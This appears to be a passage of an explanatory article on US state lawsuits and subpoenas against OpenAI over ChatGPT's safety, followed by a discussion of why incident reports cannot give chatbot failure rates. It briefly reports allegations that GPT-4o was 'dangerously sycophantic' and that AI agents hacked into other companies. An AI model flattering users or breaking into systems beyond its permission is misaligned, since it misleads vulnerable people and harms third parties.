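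These are allegations, not findings. The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so their case also covers OpenAI's public statements, which they say misled people into believing that ChatGPT was safe and adequately tested. They want courts to order changes to the product and impose financial penalties. Some of their claims concern AI agents that hacked into other companies, which is a separate matter from what a chatbot tells its users.

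OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It said no system can be perfect, but that it would keep working with experts and wants to help states develop policies for the whole industry. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement on the earlier private cases about mental health, saying that the first court filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

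All the incidents in the states' lawsuits against OpenAI may have happened before it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states doubt that the current version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to apply stricter rules for users under 18. Astra did better than its predecessor in all six areas tested, but OpenAI ran those tests with its other protections for teenagers switched on.

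Some of the claims bear directly on training. Seven private lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", as MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reported. In June 2026, New York's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* lists sycophancy among the subpoena's subjects. OpenAI said it would cooperate, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). If these cases make internal records public, the records may show what OpenAI asked its reviewers to reward and what it knew about the results, which complaints about individual conversations can't show.

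### From incidents to rates

A well-documented incident proves that a chatbot can fail in a particular way. To say how often it fails, one also has to know how many similar conversations went well:

failure rate = bad replies ÷ all conversations of the same kind.

Lawsuits and news reports cover only a small part of chatbots' bad answers and don't show how many answers chatbots give in total. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 500 million weekly users it had reported that spring, that would be about 750,000 people a week. If ChatGPT replied badly to 1% of them, 7,500 people would get a bad reply every week. At 0.1%, it would be 750. Either number could easily lead to dozens of lawsuits, so we can't infer from the lawsuits which rate is closer to the truth.

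Reports also miss some failures much more than others. A family that finds a disturbing conversation after a death may go to a lawyer or a journalist, but someone who gets a wrong date for a battle will probably never find out. Public records therefore contain far more about harmful answers than about untruthful ones, although the broadcasters' audit suggests that significant factual errors are common. The number of reports will also rise as more people use chatbots or the press takes more interest, even if chatbots are getting safer.

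It is also hard to establish that a chatbot caused harm. People in distress sometimes come to harm whether or not they have talked to a chatbot, and a transcript can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. It can still show that a reply was bad by any reasonable standard, which is enough reason to fix it.

Incident reports reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for, which developers can then measure properly. OpenAI uses these reports to identify risks, and its test of factual errors consists of conversations that users complained about. It added sycophancy to its launch checks only after the April 2025 update had reached the public.

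Estimating how often chatbots give harmful or untruthful answers in public use would require a random sample of real conversations, independent people to judge them, and a record of which model and safeguards produced each reply. Only the companies hold the conversations, and their users' privacy is a good reason not to share them freely. OpenAI's 2025 estimates for mental health came fairly close to meeting these requirements, but they gave the size of the reduction without the starting rate.
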